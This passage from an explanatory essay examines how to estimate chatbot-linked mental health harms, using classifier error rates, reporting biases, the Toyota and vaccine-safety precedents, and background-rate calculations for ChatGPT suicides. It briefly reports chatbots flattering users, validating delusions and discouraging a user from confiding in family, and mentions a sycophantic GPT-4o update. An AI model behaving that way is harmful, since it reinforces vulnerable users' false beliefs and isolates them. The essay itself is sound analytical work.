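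The survey also gives an idea of how many people medical records miss. Young people who had discussed their mental health with a clinician in the past six months were more likely than average to have asked a chatbot for advice (27.7%, against 19.2% overall), but they made up only about 30% of those who had asked. A search of clinicians' notes from those months could not have found the other 70%.

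Chatbots are cheap and available at any hour, and users don't have to watch another person react. *A bridge, not a destination* describes them as a low-stigma entry point for people who would not otherwise seek help. McBain and colleagues cite a finding that four in ten American teenagers with a recent episode of major depression receive no mental health services. For some of these teenagers, a chat log may be the first record of their distress.

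A new way to confide can therefore increase the number of known cases even if distress has not increased. Suppose 1,000 people are in distress and 400 of them tell a doctor or relative. If a chatbot becomes available and another 300 confide only in it, the number of known cases rises from 400 to 700, although nobody feels any worse. The share of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, according to two surveys by McBain's team that worded the question slightly differently. Even if young people were no more troubled in 2025, that change alone could have increased the number of worrying conversations by almost half.

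Other people say less to a chatbot than they would to a friend. Some don't trust a company with their secrets, and some know that mentioning suicide will bring up a helpline number they don't want. People with a delusion may not think anything is wrong. How much users disclose probably depends on the product too. If 60% of distressed users confide in a companion app but only 20% confide in a coding assistant, distress will look three times as common among the app's users, even if it is equally common in both groups.

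### False alarms among rare events

After a user types something worrying, software has to find it among millions of ordinary conversations. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of relevant conversations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of irrelevant conversations it leaves unflagged. When relevant conversations are rare, specificity matters far more than most people expect.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* used a classifier that had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% when compared with human reviewers. It is not OpenAI's classifier, and it looked for conversations about mental health in general, which are much more common than emergencies. But its error rates can illustrate what would happen with a rarer event. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations (0.1%) really involve the event.

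| Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87 | 4,995 | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 87 | 999 | 1.1% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 87 | 100 | 0.19% | 47% |

With 95% specificity, the classifier flags about 50 times as many conversations as are actually relevant. Even if it wrongly flags only one irrelevant conversation in a thousand, more than half of its flags are false alarms.

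In the researchers' own test, 67% of the flags were correct because relevant conversations were common in the sample. The published error rates imply that such conversations made up about 10% of the 370 tested. At a true share of 0.1%, a sample of that size would probably contain no relevant conversations, so it could not be used to measure sensitivity to a rare emergency. Finding the cases the classifier missed would also take a lot of reading, since only about one in 7,300 unflagged conversations would be relevant.

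The study's broad estimate, that 4.90% of conversations concerned mental health, is less certain than its confidence interval of 4.84% to 4.95% suggests. The interval covers only chance variation in which conversations were sampled, not the classifier's mistakes. In testing, the classifier had a specificity of 95%, which means it would flag 5% of conversations even if none were relevant. At that rate, the 4.90% could all be false positives. That is unlikely, because a test on 370 conversations measures specificity only roughly. If the true specificity were 97%, about 2.3% of the conversations would be relevant.

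OpenAI says in a footnote to its estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 0.15% of weekly users it counted as showing signs of suicidal planning were false alarms, or how many others it missed.

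False alarms also distort comparisons between products. Suppose the event occurs in 0.1% of one chatbot's conversations and 0.2% of another's, a true ratio of 2. A classifier with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 5.08% and 5.16%, a ratio of 1.02. With 99.9% specificity, the ratio would be about 1.5. False alarms can also create a difference where none exists. If both chatbots had a true share of 0.1%, but one had more users writing horror stories, specificity might be 99.8% for that chatbot and 99.9% for the other. The first would then appear to have about 1.5 times the rate of the second.

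### Accounts from people who come forward

Some counts rely on people reporting harm themselves. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. It received 137 from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health and 100 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Researchers at King's College London removed duplicates and accounts with too little detail, leaving 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. A pair of raters with clinical experience then coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

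According to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 102 of the 185 accounts described delusions, and the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. The raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present, which is understandable because they were working from short, retrospective descriptions.

The published totals and differences imply that 60% of second-hand accounts described a loss of insight (the person could not recognise that they were ill), compared with 22% of first-hand accounts. Social isolation appeared in 84% of second-hand accounts and 31% of first-hand accounts. The paper suggests that people who have lost insight may not recognise or report their own delusions, and that relatives may write in about more severe or conspicuous cases. All four deaths by suicide were necessarily reported second-hand.

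The forms created another difference between first-hand and second-hand accounts. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 54.7% of first-hand accounts and 8.9% of second-hand ones, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. The combined figure of 32.4% is therefore probably too low, and it depends on how many of the accounts came from relatives and friends. It is not good evidence that most victims had been mentally healthy.

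The paper describes its results as preliminary "signal detection" and makes no claim about prevalence or cause. It also notes that an outcome may have occurred even if nobody mentioned it. Eighty-six accounts gave a start date for the harm, mostly between April and September 2025. The paper notes that OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, or flattering. But the cluster could also be explained by growing use or by the form's launch in August 2025, since people are more likely to report recent events.

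### News stories, lawsuits and databases

Journalists select very different cases from those in the Human Line accounts. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) found 71 news articles that described a specific psychiatric crisis linked to a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) concerned a death by suicide, compared with 4 of 185 Human Line accounts (2%). Minors featured in 30% of the articles and 7% of the Human Line accounts.

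Lawsuits explain some of this. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives a journalist named people, a written complaint and often chat transcripts. Families are also more likely to sue over a death than over a lost job. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly noted another possible explanation for what happened.

The 71 articles covered only 36 distinct cases. Chung and colleagues' percentages are shares of articles, although their abstract refers to the 61 as "cases". A death covered in ten articles therefore counts ten times as much as a death covered in one.

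Incident databases draw largely on the same news stories. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the public AI Incident Database for cases where chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

Six of the 12 entries were about individuals and three were about safety tests. The other three described general patterns, and two of those accounted for nearly all of the total. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote suicide and other harms. OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT had answered these users badly, so adding them to a count of harms was a mistake.

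A similar search of the OECD's incident monitor found 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained, with a harm count of four. Estimates for 2025 from databases that rely on similar news coverage therefore range from four to 110,025.

Mengesha and colleagues trace some of the difference to how each database works. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only within a four-day window, so a story published weeks later can create a new entry. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. If a few of the busiest contributors became interested in chatbots, the number of recorded chatbot incidents would rise.

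### Toyota and stimulated reporting

A rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more harm is called *stimulated reporting*. One of the best-documented examples concerns Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated by themselves. Claims Journal's *Toyota Unintended Acceleration Linked to 89 Deaths, U.S. Says* (2010) reports that by May 2010 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had received more than 6,200 such complaints since 2000. They involved 89 deaths, up from an earlier total of 52, and the regulator had verified none of them.

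Many people suspected the electronic throttle, which replaces the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine with sensors and software. The publicity began in August 2009, when a crash near San Diego killed four people. In October, Toyota recalled cars whose floor mats could trap the accelerator. In January 2010, it recalled cars whose pedals could stick, and Congress held hearings soon afterwards.

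NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) examined the timing of the complaints. From 2000 until just before the October recall, the agency received 11 complaints about fatal Toyota incidents, involving 15 deaths, or roughly one complaint every eleven months. In the next five months it received 39 more, involving 45 deaths, or about eight complaints a month. Half of the newly reported incidents were more than two years old, and some dated back to 2001.

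The rest of the complaints followed the same pattern. Of about 3,000 unintended-acceleration complaints about Toyotas received between January 2000 and early March 2010, 71% came after the October recall was announced. Over the decade, 64% of all complaints arrived within a month of the incident. Among unintended-acceleration complaints in early 2010, only 42% arrived that quickly, and 26% concerned incidents more than a year old. A sudden wave of failures would have produced mostly complaints about recent incidents.

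Two other details suggested that publicity was increasing the number of reports. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars rose too, which a fault in Toyotas can't explain. Of the 75 fatal incidents reported by the end of 2010, 22 involved cars without an electronic throttle, so the suspected electronics could not have caused them.

NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate the electronics. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) gives three reasons why reports rise after media coverage. Drivers learn they can file a complaint, they reconsider an event they had dismissed as trivial, or they see a chance of financial gain. NASA concluded that voluntary reports can suggest what to look for but may not allow accurate estimates of how often something happens.

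The engineers tested cars, circuits and software and found no electronic cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. NHTSA concluded that most low-speed incidents happened because drivers pressed the accelerator by mistake. Data recorders in the cars it inspected supported this, except in one case where something had trapped the pedal. NHTSA attributed the rarer long, high-speed incidents mainly to floor mats.

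NASA did not completely clear the electronics. It described two hypothetical ways that unintended acceleration could occur without being detected (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2011). The mechanical defects were real, and by 2011 Toyota had recalled more than seven million cars for trapped or sticking pedals. *Additional Information on Toyota Recalls and Investigations*, a federal page, records that the company agreed to pay a further $32.425 million after two investigations. Publicity can multiply reports of a real defect, so evidence that it stimulated reporting doesn't show that a product is safe.

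An earlier case shows how publicity and design can both contribute to a high count. In the 1980s, owners of the Audi 5000 filed 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 cars, compared with 28 per 100,000 across all makes. According to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, media attention contributed to the complaint rate, including a 1986 CBS broadcast called "Out of Control". Investigators concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. But they also thought that the car's unusual pedal and seat layout made this mistake more likely, and that surges from a faulty idling system may have startled some drivers into it.

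NHTSA plotted fatal incidents by both complaint date and event date, and anyone counting chatbot cases can do the same. If reports surge after a lawsuit or a television interview but the events are spread over several years, publicity probably caused the surge. The check works less well for harms that develop gradually, because a family may have trouble saying when a delusion began.

### Comparing reports with other reports

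Drug regulators have long had to work with reports of harm without knowing how many people took each drug. In one method, *disproportionality analysis*, they use only the reports to check whether a particular harm makes up a larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about other drugs. The following invented example applies this method to two chatbots.

| | Reports of delusions | All other reports |
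|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 40 | *b* = 160 |
| Chatbot B | *c* = 20 | *d* = 380 |

The usual measure is the *reporting odds ratio*:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = (40 × 380) / (160 × 20) = 4.75

Chatbot A has one report of delusions for every 4 other reports, and Chatbot B has one for every 19. The ratio of 19 to 4 is 4.75, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 8.4. *Characteristic analysis of adverse reactions of finerenone*, a study of a kidney drug, counts a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is above 2 and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Chatbot A easily meets all three conditions.

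The method cancels out some reporting differences. If A's users were only half as likely to report any kind of problem, *a* and *b* would both halve and the ratio would stay at 4.75. A simple comparison of totals would then make A look safer than it was.

But a high ratio doesn't mean a high risk. Suppose A has 100 million users and B has 10 million. Then A has 0.4 reports of delusions per million users and B has 2, five times as many, yet A has the higher ratio. B's ratio is lower only because its users complain so much about other things, such as billing. If A's developer fixed a fault behind 80 of its 160 other reports, A's ratio would double to 9.5 without any change in delusions. The ratio would also double if a newspaper story doubled the reports of delusions about A.

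*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists media coverage, legal cases and regulators' actions among the influences on drug reports. It also says that many harms go unreported, while patients, doctors and manufacturers may each report the same harm. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) say that the number of published analyses has grown because the databases are now public. They say that misinterpreted results both cause unjustified alarm and hide true signals.

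Researchers have checked these ratios against risks measured in proper studies. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports only moderate to weak correlations and concludes that the ratios can't stand in for relative risks. A more favourable comparison, of 15 drugs and side effects, found a significant correlation, but *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* points out that this comparison used side effects already well enough established to justify regulatory action, which favoured agreement.

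Even this limited method lacks suitable data for chatbots. It needs reports about many products and kinds of problem, filed in roughly the same way. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the few laws requiring reports of AI incidents covered a narrow range of systems or harms and did not require the authorities to publish what they received. An analyst could calculate reporting odds ratios from a news-based database instead, but a ratio might be high only because journalists were more interested in one company's delusion cases than in its other failures.

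### When a few cases are enough

A few case reports have sometimes been enough to establish a cause. In 1961 two doctors, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in West Germany, separately linked severely shortened or missing limbs in newborns to thalidomide, a sedative that many women had taken early in pregnancy. Its manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that November.

A few cases were such strong evidence because the defects were distinctive and otherwise extremely rare. Suppose they normally affected one birth in 100,000. Among 100 babies exposed to the drug, a doctor would expect 0.001 cases, and the probability of seeing three or more by chance would be less than one in a billion. Even if a million doctors each watched 100 births, probably none of them would see three cases by chance, so it doesn't much matter that only doctors with striking clusters write to journals.

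At the worldwide rate of 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 100,000 chatbot users would have about nine suicides in a year if the chatbot had no effect. Twelve suicides would be weak evidence of harm, because chance alone would produce 12 or more about one year in five. Depression, divorce and job loss would also occur among users if the chatbot had no effect, since all three are common among people who have never used one.

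Some possible AI harms resemble thalidomide's in that we could identify the cause without a comparison group. If a chatbot invented a home remedy that no book or website recommended, and three users poisoned themselves with it in the same month, the source would be clear. An AI agent that deleted a customer's files would leave a record of the command. Such cases can establish that a system caused harm, but estimating how often it does so still requires a denominator.

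Delusions about AI are harder to classify. Of the 102 Human Line accounts that described delusions, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Few people had a chatbot to form that belief about before 2022, so it is distinctive. But people with psychosis often build delusions around the technology of their time, and the Vanderbilt researchers found 28 patients with delusions about AI and no documented chatbot use. The content of a delusion may show that a chatbot influenced what someone believed, but not whether that person would have become ill anyway.

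Chat logs can sometimes provide more evidence than drug reports. Drug reports often lack details such as the dose and how long the patient took the drug, whereas a complete log has the time of every session and the exact words. It can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, and whether the chatbot encouraged it or questioned it. If a chatbot makes up a false claim, and a user who had never mentioned it before acts on it an hour later, this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

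Investigators can also look at what happens when the exposure stops and restarts, as they do with suspected drug reactions. Chat logs and medical notes might show that delusions faded during a break from the chatbot and returned within days of the user resuming. But the illness can also increase use. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and may type for most of the night, so the log would show heavy use just before a crisis whether or not the chatbot caused the episode.

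Chung and colleagues found that 34 of 61 news articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. The logs that reach the public are seldom complete, because relatives and lawyers usually choose which parts to release. Even a full log omits conversations with friends, use of other chatbots and other problems in the person's life. If a log shows that a chatbot told a lonely user not to confide in his family, we still can't tell from it whether he would otherwise have confided in them.

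## Working out how many cases to expect from general-population rates

When a harm is as common as suicide, individual cases seldom reveal their cause. Investigators can still compare the number of cases among users with the number that ordinary rates predict. National statistics supply these *background rates*, usually by age and sex, and the calculation takes four steps:

1. Divide the users into groups by age, sex and country.
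2. Work out how much person-time each group contributed.
3. Multiply each group's person-time by the background rate for people of the same age, sex and country.
4. Add up the results to get the expected number of cases, and divide the observed number by it.

If *r*₁ and *t*₁ are the background rate and the person-time for the first group, and so on, the expected number is

*E* = *r*₁*t*₁ + *r*₂*t*₂ + *r*₃*t*₃ + …

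If *O* cases are observed, the *observed-to-expected ratio* is *O*/*E*. Epidemiologists call this procedure indirect standardisation, and they call the ratio a standardised mortality ratio when the cases are deaths. A ratio of 1 means that users had as many cases as the same number of people in the general population, matched by age, sex and country, would have had.

An invented example shows why age groups matter. A chatbot's users in one country contribute 1,000,000 person-years, 70% of them from people under 35. In the country as a whole, only 40% of people are under 35. A certain harm affects 12 in 100,000 people under 35 each year and 18 in 100,000 people 35 and over.

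| Age | Background rate per 100,000 | Users' person-years | Expected cases | Person-years with the country's age mix | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 12 | 700,000 | 84 | 400,000 | 48 |
| 35 and over | 18 | 300,000 | 54 | 600,000 | 108 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 138 | 1,000,000 | 156 |

An analyst who ignored age would multiply the users' person-years by the country's overall rate, 15.6 per 100,000, and expect 156 cases. If 150 cases actually occurred, the ratio of observed to expected cases would be 0.96, and the chatbot would appear slightly protective. Accounting for age gives the correct expected number, 138, which raises the ratio to 1.09 and makes the chatbot appear slightly harmful.

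Neither ratio is good evidence of anything, because the number of cases would vary from year to year even if nothing about the chatbot or its users changed. If cases occur independently, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the count is

*O* ± 1.96 × √*O*

For 150 cases, the interval is 126 to 174. Dividing both ends by the expected number gives 0.91 to 1.26 if that number is based on the users' own age mix, and 0.81 to 1.12 if it is based on the country's. Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, a modest increase or a modest decrease.

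The approximation is poor for small counts. For four cases it gives a range of 0.1 to 7.9, while the exact range is 1.1 to 10.2, calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. Both methods allow only for chance variation in the number of cases, so the true uncertainty is larger if the background rates or the person-time are wrong.

### Coincidences after vaccination

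Vaccine researchers use expected numbers because some people in any mass campaign will fall ill soon after vaccination by coincidence. Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009), in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, calculated some of these numbers in advance as countries began vaccinating against H1N1 swine flu. One concern was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system damages the nerves and sometimes causes paralysis. In the UK it affected 1.87 people per 100,000 a year. Ten million people followed for six weeks after a dose contribute about 1.15 million person-years, which gives 21.5 expected cases even if the vaccine had no effect. The same method gives 5.75 expected sudden deaths, meaning deaths within an hour of the first symptoms.

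The expected number of cases depends heavily on which ten million people get the vaccine. At the rates Black and colleagues list, ten million Finnish boys would have about 2 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome in six weeks. Ten million British men over 65 would have 53, and ten million Finnish men of that age would have 117.

Some of the gap between Finland and the UK may come from how cases were counted. The Finnish rates are based on hospital diagnosis codes that nobody checked against patients' notes. When reviewers checked such codes in an earlier investigation, they confirmed only 14% of the Guillain-Barré cases as definite and rejected 31%. An investigator who counted only confirmed cases after vaccination but took the expected number from unchecked codes could make a harmless vaccine look protective.

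A similar mismatch arises when the observed cases come from voluntary reports or the news. In 2006 Israel paused its flu vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of a dose. All four were at high risk because of their age and existing illnesses. A later analysis found that about 20 deaths within 24 hours would be expected by chance among such patients. The four were probably only the deaths that somebody had connected with the vaccine, so the difference does not show that the vaccine prevented 16 deaths.

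Health authorities have also used expected numbers during vaccination campaigns. New Zealand calculated observed-to-expected ratios as it vaccinated people against meningococcal disease. For Ontario's 2009 flu campaign, *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario* (Deeks, Lim and colleagues, 2011) estimated how many cases would occur by coincidence and how many more would occur if the vaccine raised the risk. Officials can use both numbers to judge in advance whether a real increase would be large enough to notice.

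But the method raises many false alarms. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, tested it on 93 outcomes that vaccines could not plausibly cause, using four large US health databases. At the threshold they chose, an unbiased method would wrongly flag about 5% of these outcomes. The background-rate method flagged 30% to 100% when the rates were unadjusted, depending on the vaccine and database. After adjustment for age and sex, 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40%.

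One likely reason is that people usually get vaccines from a doctor or nurse, who may record other health problems at the same visit. Li and colleagues used background rates from the period after a random clinic visit. Together with the age and sex adjustment, this reduced false alarms for one vaccine from 70% to 30% in one database. The method was better at detecting real increases. When the researchers added cases to the data to simulate a vaccine multiplying the risk by 1.5 to 4, it missed no more than 20% of these increases. Recalibrating the results brought false alarms down to the intended level, but the method then missed more of the simulated increases.

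### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In 1976, a comparison of this kind revealed a real excess. After a new strain of swine flu appeared at an army base in New Jersey, the US vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account. Shortly after the campaign began, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic. The deaths caused a press frenzy, but investigators found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible.

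Then doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. Officials had to work out whether there were more cases than expected and, if so, whether the increase was real or came from looking harder for cases. They halted the campaign on 16 December. There was still no sign that the new flu was spreading, so even a small risk from the vaccine was hard to justify.

Schonberger and colleagues (1979), in *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, analysed 1,098 patients who fell ill between October 1976 and January 1977. Of these, 532 had been vaccinated before they fell ill and 543 had not been vaccinated. The two counts are almost equal, but only about a fifth of Americans had been vaccinated.

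The background rate among unvaccinated American adults over the same months was 0.22 cases per million people a week, according to the National Academies' *Influenza Vaccines and Neurological Complications*. At that rate, 45 million people would have about 60 cases in the six weeks after vaccination. The rate among vaccinated adults was 7.6 times the background rate (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 8.6), which meant 8.8 additional cases per million vaccinated people, or nearly 400 in all.

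Other details pointed to the vaccine. Among vaccinated patients, 52% fell ill in the second or third week after vaccination, whereas coincidental cases would have been spread evenly over the weeks. Guillain-Barré syndrome often follows an infection, but only 33% of vaccinated patients had been acutely ill in the previous four weeks, compared with 62% of unvaccinated patients. This suggests that something else triggered many of the vaccinated patients' cases.

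The size of the excess remained in dispute. During litigation over the vaccine, critics attacked the original calculations, and a court ordered the release of the data. Langmuir, Bregman and colleagues (1984), in *An epidemiologic and clinical evaluation of Guillain-Barré syndrome*, sorted the adult patients by how far their paralysis or weakness had spread, without knowing who had been vaccinated. Only the extensive cases clustered in the weeks after vaccination.

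For these cases they tried two background rates. One was the national rate among unvaccinated people, 0.14 per million a week, but doctors might have missed many unvaccinated patients, especially after the campaign ended. The other, 0.275, came from Michigan and a Minnesota county, where case-finding seemed more complete.

| Background rate per million a week | Expected cases in six weeks | Observed cases | Ratio | Cases attributed to the vaccine |
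|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 36 | 282 | 7.75 | 246 |
| 0.275 | 71 | 282 | 3.96 | 211 |

The expected and observed counts in this table follow from the published ratios and excesses. Doubling the background rate roughly halves the ratio but lowers the number of cases attributed to the vaccine by only 14%, because the expected number is small either way. No plausible error in the background rate could explain the excess.

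Researchers later went back to the medical records in Michigan and Minnesota and had neurologists assess the cases without knowing who had been vaccinated. They found a relative risk of 7.10 (*Reassessment of the association between Guillain-Barré syndrome and receipt of swine influenza*, 1991).

### Suicides among ChatGPT users

The same calculation for chatbots gives a much larger expected number. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* cites a February 2026 figure from OpenAI of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If that number held for a year, those users would contribute 900 million person-years. At the worldwide rate of 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide if ChatGPT had no effect, or about 220 a day.

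Suppose ChatGPT caused 500 additional suicides a year. The observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.006. But chance alone would move the yearly total by up to about 550 in either direction in 95% of years. Even with a complete record of users' deaths and exact background rates, an investigator could not reliably distinguish the 500 deaths from chance. For the investigator to have an 80% probability of detecting an effect in one year's data, ChatGPT would have to cause about 800 additional deaths that year.

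The background rates are imprecise. The figure of 8.9 is rounded to one decimal place, which alone could shift the expected number of deaths by 450 in either direction. Research groups also disagree about the total. WHO estimates 727,000 suicides for 2021, while Go Eastern Oregon's *A Suicide Death Occurs Every 43 Seconds Worldwide* reports an estimate of about 746,000 a year from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. That 2.6% difference amounts to about 2,100 of the expected deaths among ChatGPT users.

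The rate may also have changed. According to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), it fell from 9.0 in 2019 to 8.9 in 2021, and even that small a drop lowers the expected count in this calculation by 900 deaths. WHO (2026) has since released health estimates up to 2023, so an investigator repeating the calculation should check the suicide rate there.

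Age causes a larger error. The 8.9 figure is an age-standardised rate, which WHO calculates for a fixed mix of ages to compare countries and years fairly. It isn't designed to predict deaths among ChatGPT's users, who include few young children. A rough correction is possible because WHO also reports that 56% of suicides occur before age 50. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, half are 15 to 49 and a quarter are older. The table below ignores the small number of suicides among under-15s and assumes that 90% of ChatGPT's users are 15 to 49 and the rest are older.

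| Age | Suicides per 100,000 a year | ChatGPT users | Expected suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 49 | 10.3 | 810 million | 83,000 |
| 50 and over | 16.2 | 90 million | 15,000 |
| Total | | 900 million | 98,000 |

This rough correction adds 18,000 deaths to the expected number, 36 times the effect the investigator is looking for. The new total depends on a guess about users' ages. If 11% of users were aged 50 or over instead of 10%, the expected number would rise by about 530. An error of one percentage point in the age mix could hide a real effect of 500 deaths or produce a false one. The table still doesn't adjust for sex or country.

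Counting the observed deaths would be difficult too. Death certificates don't record whether someone used a chatbot, so investigators would have to link OpenAI's accounts to death registers in many countries. Our World in Data's *Reported suicide rates* warns that stigma and legal concerns lead many countries to under-report suicides. If investigators took the observed deaths from those registers but the expected deaths from estimates that correct for under-reporting, a harmless chatbot would appear to prevent suicides.

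A few dozen lawsuits over suicides therefore do not show that ChatGPT has raised the suicide rate. The deaths in those lawsuits are less than 0.1% of the suicides that would occur among its users anyway, and some of those users would have discussed their troubles with it shortly before they died. The small number of lawsuits does not rule out an increase either, because lawsuits cover only the deaths that somebody blamed on ChatGPT.

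An ordinary overall suicide rate among ChatGPT users also wouldn't show that ChatGPT causes no deaths. Even if investigators counted exactly as many deaths as they expected, chance variation alone could hide hundreds of deaths caused or prevented each year. With realistic errors in the rates, the number could be in the thousands.

### Where an increase would be easier to detect

The 1976 vaccine caused nearly 400 additional cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, fewer than the 500 additional suicides in the ChatGPT example, but the excess was obvious because only about 60 cases were expected. Chatbot researchers can also make an excess easier to see by studying a narrower group of users or a rarer outcome, so that fewer cases are expected. The table shows how easy it would be to see 500 additional cases at different expected numbers if the background rates could be wrong by 5%.

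| Expected cases | Ratio with 500 additional cases | Chance variation (95%) | Effect of a 5% error in the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.006 | ±554 | ±4,000 |
| 8,000 | 1.06 | ±175 | ±400 |
| 800 | 1.63 | ±55 | ±40 |

As the expected number of cases grows, chance variation grows with its square root, while the effect of an error in the rates grows in proportion to it. Above about 1,500 expected cases, a 5% error in the rates matters more than chance, so adding users doesn't help much. This may also partly explain why Li and colleagues saw so many false alarms. In a large enough database, even a slight mismatch between vaccinated people and the background population becomes statistically significant.

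Studying a narrower group helps only if the harm is concentrated there. Suppose a group accounts for 800 expected suicides, 1% of the total. If all 500 additional deaths occurred in that group, the increase would be obvious. If they were spread evenly over all users, only 5 would occur in the group, far too few to notice.

A companion app popular with teenagers might be a good candidate for this method. Suppose its users aged 15 to 19 contribute 2 million person-years in a country where 10 in 100,000 people of that age die by suicide each year. The expected number of deaths is 200, and chance could move the observed number by about 28 in either direction. An increase of 25%, or 50 deaths, would exceed that variation, and a 5% error in the background rate would change the expected number by only 10. The same 50 additional deaths would be undetectable among all 900 million ChatGPT users.

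Investigators have to choose the group before they see where the cases are. Black and colleagues cite a calculation that 55% of California's census tracts, small areas used for counting the population, would have a statistically raised rate of at least one type of cancer by chance alone. Similarly, an analyst who tried 100 combinations of age, country and app would find an apparent excess in two or three even if chatbots were harmless. A pattern found this way can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires new cases.

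The group being studied also needs its own background rate. National statistics don't give a suicide rate for people like the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, who are a natural group to study because a chatbot's replies may matter most to them. Their rate would be much higher than the general population's even if the chatbot treated them well, so a high ratio of observed to expected suicides would not show whether the chatbot had raised it.

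Rare outcomes pose a similar problem. Suppose that each year one in 100,000 people over 50 has a first psychotic episode with no earlier sign of mental illness. Ten million person-years of chatbot use in that age group would include about 100 such episodes by coincidence, and a rise to 150 would be clear. But we could calculate the expected number only if hospitals had counted these episodes by the same definition before chatbots existed, and no earlier rate can exist for delusions that a chatbot is conscious.

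A single set of records may contain too few cases of a very rare outcome. *Guillain-Barré syndrome and influenza A (H1N1) 2009 monovalent inactivated vaccines* (2013) addressed this problem for the 2009 swine flu vaccine by pooling data from six US monitoring systems, which had given somewhat different results and covered about 23 million vaccinated people. It found a small increase in risk. At the UK background rate, 23 million people would have about 50 cases in six weeks, and chance could raise or lower the total by 14, or 0.6 cases per million people. In one system with a sixth of those people, the margin would be about 1.5 per million, which could easily hide a small increase. Chatbot companies could pool their data in the same way if they counted users and cases by the same rules.

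General-population rates also become less useful as chatbots spread, because the general population increasingly consists of chatbot users. Suppose half the people in a country use a chatbot that doubles their risk of some harm, from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000. The national rate rises to 15, so comparing users with the national rate gives a ratio of 1.33 instead of 2. If everyone used the chatbot, the ratio would be 1 however dangerous it was. Li and colleagues describe a flu vaccine study in which a comparison with historical rates missed a possible rise in seizures that another method detected. This may be because the historical rates included seizures caused by the previous season's vaccine.

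Rates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoid this problem, but other influences on suicide have changed since then. In the US, suicides peaked in 2022, fell through 2024 and rose by nearly 250 in 2025, according to provisional figures in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). An investigator who used the 2022 rate to calculate expected deaths for 2024 would find slightly fewer suicides than expected among users, even if ChatGPT had not contributed to the decline.

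## When users differ from the general population

An expected number based on national rates assumes that, without the AI, users would have come to harm as often as other people of the same age, sex and country. Occupational researchers found early on that this kind of assumption can be badly wrong. In 1885 William Ogle, who compiled mortality statistics for England and Wales, noticed that people in strenuous occupations died at lower rates than people in easier ones or without work. Strenuous jobs attracted and kept strong people, while those too ill for them took easier jobs or had no work. Shah (2009), in *Healthy worker effect phenomenon*, credits McMichael with naming this the *healthy worker effect* in 1974.

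### The healthy worker effect

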